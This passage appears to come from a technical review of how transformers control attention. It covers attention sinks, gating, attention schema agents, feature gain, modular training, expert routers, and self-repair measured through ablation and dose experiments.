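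Some of that damage may be unrelated to attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) argues that massive activations also compress the model's representations in the middle layers, because one token's vector becomes so long that it dominates the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. A sink can therefore supply a constant that later layers rely on, and zeroing the activations would disturb that too.

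Fixing the massive activations at their mean for every text does no harm, so they can't carry the information that makes a head dormant on one token and active on the next. They provide a place to put unneeded attention, but whether a head uses it on a given token must depend on something that varies, such as the query or the keys of competing tokens.

### Control signals at either end

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella looked for the signals that send a language model's attention head to a sink, using their method for tracing attention to low-dimensional signals from earlier components. In the names task, they found signals that implement the sink, which they call control signals. In GPT-2, these signals are on the token the head attends to, as one would expect if the first token's unusual key attracts the attention. In Gemma-2 2B, they are on the token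 the head attends from. A signal there enters the head's query, so it could in principle make the head dormant on some tokens and not others. Both findings come from one narrow task and don't establish whether the same signals control dormancy in ordinary text.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) attributes sinks to signals in the directions where the model's vocabulary matrices are weakest. These signals have little direct effect on the predicted word, so components can use them to influence attention without changing the output much.

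### Whether a transformer needs sinks

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need attention sinks to solve one kind of task. Each sequence contains a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo modelled the task on real heads, including one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

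The proof for a single layer works by contradiction. If the head put a substantial share of its attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, its value matrix would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, so it couldn't output their average there. As the permitted error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must approach one at every position after the start token except the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

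Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task without a sink. It replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. As the theory predicts, trained models had strong sinks with softmax and none with the alternative. The theorems cover attention without gates, and Ran-Milo says that gated models can avoid sinks.

However, sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Adding a normalisation step to the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Another type of normalisation cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0%. Both changes slightly improved perplexity.

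A model that has learned to rely on massive activations thus needs them, but a model can be trained to work without them. Ablation cannot show this, because it tests only the solution that training found. Sun, Chen and colleagues had obtained a similar result with GPT-2 by giving every head an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

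### Replacing the sink with a gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a direct way to do nothing. Their gate acts after the head has blended the values and before the output matrix W_O:

gated output = blended values × sigmoid(x · W_gate)

Here x is the normalised residual stream at the reading position, W_gate is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid gives numbers between 0 and 1. The gate can have one number for each head or one for each entry of the head's output. It can shut a head at one position and open it at the next, regardless of the attention weights.

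Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
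| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same setting for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

This is strong evidence that many sinks exist to silence heads. The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close almost fully, separately for each head, depending on the query token. A gate on the values depends instead on the token being attended to, so it can't silence a head for one query and leave it on for another. This gate removed most of the massive activations but left a large sink, which again shows that sinks and massive activations are separable.

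Gating improved quality modestly. With one gate number per output entry, accuracy rose from 58.79% to 60.82% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.92% to 55.27% on school mathematics problems. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, since larger models without gates reached a perplexity of 5.953 at best. The gain was smaller in a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130.

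Removing the sink probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The gate that never fell below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged, yet it reduced perplexity nearly half as much as the best gate did. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

The gated and ungated models differed most when Qiu and colleagues extended them to texts of 128,000 tokens, four times the length used in the final stage of training. On a long-text benchmark, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65, although their scores had been almost equal at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model's sinks adapt poorly to the change in position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation. They released their models, which they describe as the first without attention sinks.

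Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the main result in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current residual stream removed most of the sinks with little effect on perplexity, while gates that depended only on the token's identity or position left strong sinks. Gates are controlling components in known places, but they don't determine which token a head selects. These experiments compared separately trained models, so they don't measure how closing one gate would affect a model that has already been trained.

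### Sinks that carry something

A head can attend heavily to one position and still affect the model's output. Fesser and colleagues distinguish suppressing sinks, which suppress the head's output, from broadcasting sinks, which make the head add roughly the same substantial vector at every position. They found both in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. The suppressing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcasting sinks were mostly in deeper layers and had value vectors of normal length.

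Interventions supported the distinction between suppressing and broadcasting sinks. Zeroing the value at a suppressing sink barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted the representation. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did have an effect.

A sink can send other tokens the same values for every image. Some vision transformers have extra learned tokens called registers, which absorb much of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks in the image. When Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed all the registers in one such model at their average values in every layer, its image classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The registers evidently supplied useful constants, much as massive activations do in language models. In image generators, even the strongest sinks may matter little. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion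 Transformers* (2026) identified the most-attended tokens separately at each step of generation, and found that they almost never included the first token. Suppressing the contribution of these most-attended tokens did not reduce image quality on standard measures.

When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with output gates, the suppressing sinks disappeared but broadcasting sinks became more common. Adding a separate pathway for information shared across the whole image reduced the broadcasting sinks, though some remained. Of the variants they tested, the one with both gates and the pathway also did best on tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image.

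## Networks built or trained to have separable control

Designers who build a controller into a network know where it is, so they can remove it and see how the network behaves without it. In an ordinary language model, a weak effect from an ablation is ambiguous, because the researchers may have removed the wrong part or there may be no separate part to find.

These experiments show that a network can use a separate controller, but not that ordinary training produces one. In the most informative cases, the designers supplied spare capacity and let training determine whether the network used it for control.

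### Agents that track their own attention

Attention schema theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called an attention schema. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) argues that attention is too complex and variable to control efficiently without such a model.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested the idea with a game that Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) later adapted in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. A ball, shown as one black pixel, moves down a grid, and an agent has to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. At each step, random noise turns about half the pixels black everywhere except in a small attention window, so the ball is hidden unless it is inside the window. The window starts around the ball, and the agent has to move it to follow the ball. Wilterson and Graziano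 gave some agents a second grid that always showed the window's location. Agents needed this hard-wired schema to learn to control the window.

Piefke and colleagues removed the fixed link between the two grids by putting a black square in the second grid that the agent moved separately from the window. The square was the same size as the window and started in the same place. They rewarded the agent for keeping the ball in the window and for catching it, but not for what it did with the square. The table gives their average rewards at the original noise level, converted to percentages.

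| Agent | Steps with the ball in the window | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square itself | 97% | 93% |
| Same agent, square moved at random | 62% | 49% |
| Same agent, square removed | 40% | 28% |
| Trained without a square | 45% | 29% |
| Trained with a hard-wired copy of the window | 97% | 94% |

The agent had never seen an empty second grid in training, so removing the square may have hurt its performance only because the input was unfamiliar. Moving the square at random is a fairer test of whether the agent needs the square, and this still roughly halved the number of balls caught.

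To check whether the square served as a schema, the researchers trained another network to locate the window from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. But it was also right 40% of the time when the square moved at random, presumably because the square and the window start together and both move down one row per step. The agent's learned use of the square therefore accounts for the rise from 40% to 61%. Accuracy was 60% with the noisy image alone and 81% with the image and the square together. The agent did about as well with this imperfect square as with one that followed the window exactly.

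The square mattered most at intermediate noise levels. When noise turned every pixel outside the window black, the window was visible as a clear patch, and moving the square at random made little difference. Even then, the square carried some learned information about the window, so a researcher who looked only for that information would have identified a controller that the agent hardly needed. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent per noise level, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

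This is good evidence that training can turn spare capacity into a necessary part of attention control, but weaker evidence that such a part would form on its own, because the designers supplied the square and limited it to three moves. Piefke and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with an unstructured resource. Testing whether the square is sufficient to direct the window would also require moving the square during a trial and checking whether the window moved to match.

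### Controllers that mask attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built a controller that acts on the attention mechanism directly. Their agents see part of a two-dimensional world, divided into patches, and an attention layer selects among the patches. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, reads the output of this layer and does two things:

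1. It predicts the final output of attention, and training penalises the squared error of the prediction.
2. It produces a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores. A one leaves a patch available and a zero suppresses it.

Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others: attention with no controller, and attention with a controller before it, after it, or in parallel with it. They used two games. In one, a team of agents had to avoid moving ghosts, and in the other, two agents had to clean a maze together. The masking controller did best in both, but they call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

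They then tested four variants of the design. The first had no mask, the second applied the mask to the agent's choice of action, and the third applied it to the output of attention, which is closer to the output gates that Qiu and colleagues put into language models. In the fourth, the part of the agent that chooses actions received the predicted attention output instead of the real one. The original design and the fourth variant did best, so acting on attention itself was better than gating its output. However, the fourth variant's success suggests that some of the benefit may come from the prediction.

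Each of these versions was a separately trained agent, so the comparison shows which design trains best. Measuring the effect of losing the controller would require setting every entry of the mask to one in an agent that had already been trained. Piefke and colleagues made that kind of change to a trained agent when they randomised the square, and the damage was much larger than the differences between Liu's designs.

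In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted Liu's design to images. Their networks learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The networks with a schema also learned to predict their own attention, which was given 5% of the weight in training. Farrell and colleagues then froze everything except each network's final block and trained that block to distinguish another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones.

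Networks with an attention schema were better at judging another agent's attention, and other networks could classify their attention patterns more easily. Farrell and colleagues attribute these improvements to the schema because added complexity did not produce a general benefit. The tasks provide little evidence of how well an agent controls its own attention. However, the second result shows that adding a controller changed the attention patterns the network learned, so a network trained without a controller is not equivalent to one whose controller is removed after training. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) extends the idea to a controller inside transformers.

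### Turning up features in vision networks

In feature gain, the experimenter acts as the controller. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* (Lindsay and Miller, 2018) uses VGG-16, a vision network already trained to classify photographs. Each of its 13 convolutional layers contains many feature maps, and the units in a map respond to the same visual feature at different places in the image. Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's last layer with 20 separate classifiers, each judging whether one kind of object is present.

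The test images were difficult. Some showed two photographs laid transparently over each other, and others showed four photographs in a grid. Without any gain, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, where guessing gives 50%. To direct attention to a category, Lindsay and Miller multiplied the response of every unit in a feature map by

1 + β × f

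Here f measures how strongly the map responds to the category compared with its average response, and is negative if it responds less than average. β sets the overall strength. At a β of 0.75, a map with an f of 0.38 responds 28.5% more strongly. Setting β to zero restores the original network exactly, so an experimenter can remove this controller without damaging anything else.

Gain worked best at the last convolutional layer, where it raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images, to about 83%, and by 22.8 points on the grids, to about 78%. The gain depended on the category being asked about, not on whether the object was present, so it didn't reveal the answer. But Lindsay and Miller picked the best strength for each layer and category, so the improvements would probably be smaller with a strength fixed in advance.

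Reversing the sign of f lowered performance, which rules out the possibility that any change to the network's activity would help. Some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to report that the object was present. As β rose, correct detections increased first, then false alarms increased too, until overall accuracy fell. Applying gain at the last convolutional layer still gave a better balance of correct detections and false alarms than lowering the classifier's threshold.

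Gain in the earlier layers helped less. Turning up maps that prefer a category in one layer doesn't necessarily activate the maps that prefer it in the next. Applying gain to all the layers at once did no better than applying it to one. Lindsay and Miller also calculated how much changing each map would help the classifier, and set the gains according to that instead. In the middle layers, these gains worked better than gains based on the maps' preferences. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.2 in the early layers and about 0.5 in the last ones. Some maps that strongly preferred a category made the network less likely to recognise it. What a component responds to is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of turning it up.

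Later work changed parts of this set-up. A test of specificity needs to show whether attending to one category harms the recognition of others, which separate yes-or-no classifiers don't show. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* keeps the network's original choice among 1,000 categories and measures how attention both helps and harms recognition as it gets stronger. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* (2023) separates gain from the other changes that accompany attention to a place in an image, such as shifts in the area each unit responds to. In its model of the visual system, gain improved performance, but the other changes did not when they were the size expected in primates.

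In these models, the experimenter decides what to amplify. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) instead describes a vision model that learns its own gating signals and sends them through top-down and sideways connections. After training on recognition and segmentation, the model could also search for objects and filter out distractors. Training can therefore produce useful gain control, but a signal carried by connections across the network is harder to remove cleanly than a single number β.

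### Supervising every layer

Another approach leaves the attention heads in place and changes how the network learns. It aims to stop components from duplicating each other's work, so that ablating a head has a clear effect. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, starts from the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for an ablated head. Kerce trained two small transformers with the same design, each with six layers of six heads. The control learned in the usual way, from errors in the final prediction. The other also had to predict the next token from the residual stream at every earlier layer:

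loss = final loss + 0.1 × Σ (ℓ + 1)/6 × loss at layer ℓ, summing over layers 0 to 4

This per-layer supervision rewards each layer for making progress by itself. It changed how the model worked, since 26% of the supervised model's predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. This is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded early predictions.

Kerce then chose pairs of heads by their attention patterns, set their output to zero, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The "entity" heads attend to people and things already mentioned, and the "anchor" heads attend to grammatical landmarks. In a Winograd problem, only general knowledge can settle what a pronoun refers to.

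| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Supervised model | Control | Stated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd problems | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The main claim, that supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger, comes from these three ratios. The largest ratio is the least meaningful because it divides an average of 1.15 by an average of 0.05, and the 95% confidence intervals for both include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 in the supervised model and −0.12 to 0.23 in the control). Since the denominator may be zero, the ratio could have almost any value. Both averages are also positive, so removing the heads slightly helped, if it had any effect.

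Kerce gives two sets of figures for the capitalization result and doesn't explain the difference. One set is −11.4% for the supervised model and −2.1% for the control, but a heat map of the same ablations gives −2.7% and −0.7%. The ratio with the smaller figures is 3.9. Either way, the result is based on eight cases.

The heat map also weakens the claim that only the supervised model assigns separate tasks to separate heads. In the supervised model, removing the entity heads changed capitalization by −2.7% and gender by −0.2%, which looks selective. But the largest effect in the heat map is in the control, where removing the entity heads changed gender by −3.3%. The heat map has no figure for the anchor heads' effect on capitalization, which is needed to show a double dissociation.

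The spread of the Winograd results is more convincing than their average. The effect of removing the heads on individual problems had a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control. The removed heads therefore seem to matter more for particular answers in the supervised model, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. The narrow spread in the control may mean that its heads contributed less to begin with. Kerce attributes it to compensation, but all the removed heads are in the last of the six layers, with only one MLP after them, so neither model has many later components that could compensate.

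Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both models, but training can give a head a different role in each. If the attention patterns used to identify the entity heads came mainly from the supervised model, the two heads removed from the control were more or less arbitrary. Choosing the heads separately in each model and repeating the training several times would make the comparison fairer. Kerce reports neither repeated training runs nor the models' overall prediction loss.

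Scaling the entity heads from 0 to 1.5 times their normal strength changed capitalization smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. This is encouraging for adjustable control, but it comes from the same heads and eight cases. The entity heads are selecting heads, and the experiment doesn't show what directs them. Every head in both models has a learned gate computed from that head's query, so ablating the gates would have tested a controlling component in a known place.

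### Keeping information in separate streams

A designer can also restrict where components write, because components that share a residual stream can easily take over one another's functions. OpenAI instead removed connections in its 2025 weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, split the residual stream into two parts. One part holds the original tokens and never changes. The attention heads and MLPs write only to the other part, and the model adds the two for its final prediction. They call this a late-fusion model. The separation is incomplete because the heads and MLPs read from both parts at every layer.

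They trained it and three other six-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The late-fusion model had a prediction loss of 1.906, about 5% above the standard transformer's 1.811. A version that also stopped the MLPs from mixing information between heads had a loss of 2.102, 16% above the standard transformer's. The separation may not account for all of the increase in loss, because the separated models were also smaller. The standard transformer had 22.2 million parameters, the late-fusion model 18.5 million, and the most restricted version 13.4 million.

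The separation did make some heads easier to find. The late-fusion model's five best heads for matching a pronoun to the earlier noun it referred to were all in two neighbouring layers, while the standard model's best heads were scattered. The best head in each model was similarly accurate, giving that noun its highest attention 48.3% of the time in the late-fusion model and 46.9% in the standard model.

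Kerce and Fox also tested whether they could remove one influence on attention without disturbing another. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", attention from "it" should favour the key, because the key is the tool, whichever noun comes last. They suppressed the heads whose attention depended most on word order, then measured how much more attention the models gave to the tool than to the container. They report that this did little harm in the late-fusion model (an effect size of −0.158 standard deviations) but caused "catastrophic entanglement" in baselines (−0.672).

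The second figure comes from the most restricted version of the paper's own design. The standard transformer's effect size was −0.298, so the late-fusion model's advantage over it was about twofold instead of fourfold. The late-fusion model also had little preference for the tool to begin with. It gave the tool only 0.0058 more attention than the container before the suppression and 0.0008 more afterwards, a fall of 86%. This was a larger proportional fall than in the most restricted version, where the preference fell by 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068.

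The location of the suppressed heads could also explain some of the difference. In the late-fusion model, five of the seven were in the last two layers, so they had few later heads to influence. In the standard transformer, most were in the first two layers, where their output could affect attention in all later layers. Comparing heads at similar depths would show whether separating the streams reduces side effects or just moves these heads to later layers.

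In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) also tested a less restrictive design. They let attention update one stream and MLPs update the other, and varied how freely heads could exchange information.

| Mixing between heads | Prediction loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number for each pair of heads, in attention only | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention, unrestricted in MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
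| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Kerce and Fox recommend the second option, which they report raises the loss by 2.5%. But all four models in this comparison already have two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the streams raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%. The total increase over an ordinary transformer is therefore probably higher than 2.5%.

Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random word vectors raised the loss by 28%, less than removing it did, although Kerce and Fox describe replacement as worse. The two streams carry different information, but it is unclear whether either one controls attention, because every head computes its queries and keys from the sum of both. Removing a stream therefore changes both where heads attend and what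 they can copy, and the experiment measured only the loss, which cannot separate these effects.

### A router whose choices often matter little

Mixture-of-experts models have a built-in controller, the router, which chooses a few experts for each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested how much those experts matter in OLMoE, a language model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. For every token, OLMoE's router activates eight experts per layer and weights their outputs.

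They set the outputs of the active experts to zero, starting with the highest-weighted one, at one layer and one token position at a time. In the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by at most about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which lowers that probability by about 35%.

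Engmann and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy among experts. But the whole expert layer may matter little for a single prediction, since removing seven of its eight experts at one position takes away most of what they add there and still has little effect. Removing all eight would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so their results don't imply that a model could lose seven experts in every layer at once.

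Engmann and colleagues then checked whether statistics about experts predict which experts matter. Engineers who shrink these models often remove experts that the router seldom uses or whose outputs are small. The team tested four such statistics at five layers each in OLMoE and two other models. At 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic gave a reliable prediction.

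The weight the router gave an expert at that token did little better. It predicted the damage reliably only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was still small (0.23 standard deviations). So in most of the layers tested, a component can be easy to locate and can control which experts run, yet the choice among those experts has little measurable effect on the next word.

These experiments removed experts the router had chosen but did not change the router. Sending tokens to experts it had ranked low would test more directly whether its selection is necessary.

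## Redundancy and self-repair after a part is switched off

If either of two heads can steer a name mover on its own, switching them off one at a time will suggest that neither is necessary, even though switching off both destroys the name mover's selection.

Accuracy can also stay the same after a single ablation even if neither part can take over the other's function. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits because two heads add 2 each and the rest of the model subtracts 1. Removing one head reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −1, which makes the answer wrong. Each head adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, whereas in self-repair, other components change their contributions after the ablation. Accuracy can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring what the remaining components contribute.

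### Single and joint removal in sorting models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each model had 16 heads and 4 MLPs. Ye ranked these 20 parts first by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a part's weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when each part was switched off. Some parts ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by lost accuracy, and Ye calls these "Gradient Bloats".

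Removing the parts one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In two models, removing them together reduced accuracy to zero, although single removals had lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in one model and raised it slightly in the other.

Ye's estimate that the joint damage is 14 times what the single removals predict is too high, because it divides the joint loss by the average loss from one part instead of the summed losses from all the parts removed. Across the ten models, 35 heads met the definition, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint removals covered those heads, the summed losses would be about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times that. One model shows no excess. Its loss averaged 9 points for single removals and was 14 for the joint removal, less than the 18 expected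 from removing even two parts.

Ye infers that these parts compensate for one another. However, a list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place, so several small losses could also add up to a sudden collapse without any compensation. Either way, removing the parts one at a time badly understated their combined effect. In a separate test on the same task, removing two of them lowered the score by 25.4 points. Removing two parts of the opposite type, which have small gradients but seem important when removed one at a time, lowered it by 13.9 points. Both figures varied widely between models.

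### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they removed the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small and backup heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it has to learn to work without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the direct effects again.

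In examples studied by McGrath and colleagues, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the preferred word's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. When the researchers removed layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs lowering the logit less, rather than from other heads taking over.

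Removing a whole layer is a crude intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads. They also used ordinary text from the training data instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct next token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

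Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mainly for heads in later layers. On average, it restored only part of what the switched-off head had contributed. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

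Part of the self-repair comes from how the model rescales the residual stream, rather than from another head or MLP. Before producing its output, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks what remains less. Rushing and Nanda put this effect at around 30%, as a rough indication. They describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect.

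Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The definition counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though the neuron has not replaced any of the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least a tenth of the head's effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so the repair doesn't have a fixed location either.

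GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when the model is intact. When researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to move names. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually act on first.

Nearly all this evidence concerns heads that directly affect the next word. A head that controls attention may have no direct effect on it, so these measurements would miss any repair of its function. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token heads, which steer induction heads, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

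### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has one explanation. An ordinary ablation compares the network only with and without the part, so it can't show whether another component switches on after the damage or was responding in proportion to the part's signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of that signal.

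Ahmad and colleagues studied how four language models judged whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

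Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal signal, 0 favors neither verdict, and −1 is the signal the neuron gives for the partner. The table shows the dose that zero ablation (v = 0) gives for two made-up pairs of activations.

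| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the current statement | 2 | 5 |
| Activation on the partner | −4 | 3 |
| Midpoint m | −1 | 4 |
| Difference Δ | −6 | −2 |
| Dose from zero ablation | +1/3 | −4 |

In the first pair, zeroing the neuron leaves a third of its normal signal in place. In the second, zero is far below both natural activations, so zeroing the neuron produces a signal for the opposite verdict that is four times as strong as the partner's. When an experimenter zeroes a neuron on many prompts, the size of the change therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter doesn't control it.

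Other ablations have the same problem. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs. Resample ablation within the task gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement with the same verdict or the opposite one. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from uneven doses.

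### Counterweights and relays

The researchers then held the core at several doses and measured how much later units contributed to the lead of the correct verdict. For this they replaced each unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the matching dose. The contribution E approximately followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

The first term is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a positive γ are relays, which pass the core's signal on, while those with a negative γ are counterweights, which work against it.

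One late neuron in Gemma has an own value of −0.33 and a γ of −0.73 on true statements. In the intact model, it lowers the correct verdict's lead by 1.06 logits. With the core neutral it lowers the lead by 0.33, and with the core reversed it raises the lead by 0.40. The neuron was already opposing the core before any damage, and its opposition shrank in proportion to the core's signal. Someone who had only neutralised the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 logits and might mistake this for repair.

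A counterweight can also look like a dormant backup. One Mistral neuron has an own term of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, which nearly cancel when the core is at its normal strength. The neuron therefore appears idle in the intact model but adds about 0.095 logits when the core is neutral. If the linear relationship holds, the neuron was responding to the core all along.

Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 chosen units that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportions could differ in a sample chosen another way.

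Each line was fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested at 0.5 and −0.5, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude for units whose reading directions more closely matched the core's writing direction (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The weights can therefore give a rough ranking of the units that will seem to compensate, but they don't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

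### The same test in the names circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the names task, using two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup heads. Two of the others barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled a head it depends on.

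One of the negative name movers had a slope γ of −0.89, while the next largest in magnitude was −0.13. Most of the apparent repair therefore seems to come from this head, which suppresses the name less when the name movers promote it less. The backup heads also respond, but far more weakly.

The size of a head's slope correlated with how well the name movers' output matched its query weights (0.82), but not with the match to its key or value weights. The name movers may therefore influence later heads by changing where they attend, which would make them controlling components as well as selecting heads. However, the evidence is a correlation across ten heads, and the experiment did not measure where the later heads attended.

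### How much the dose law explains

The law holds only for doses between 1 and −1. Below −1 the response usually flattens, so the law's straight line overestimates the effect. Many ordinary ablations fall outside this range. In GPT-2, mean ablation fell outside it on 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other. For those pairs, the law can't be used to calculate the size of the apparent repair.

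Even within the range, a curve fits better than a straight line. On the doses that Ahmad and colleagues held back, a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, weighted for measurement uncertainty. The evidence supports a smooth, gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one. A gradual response is still evidence against backups that stay off until the core fails, at least for the units tested.

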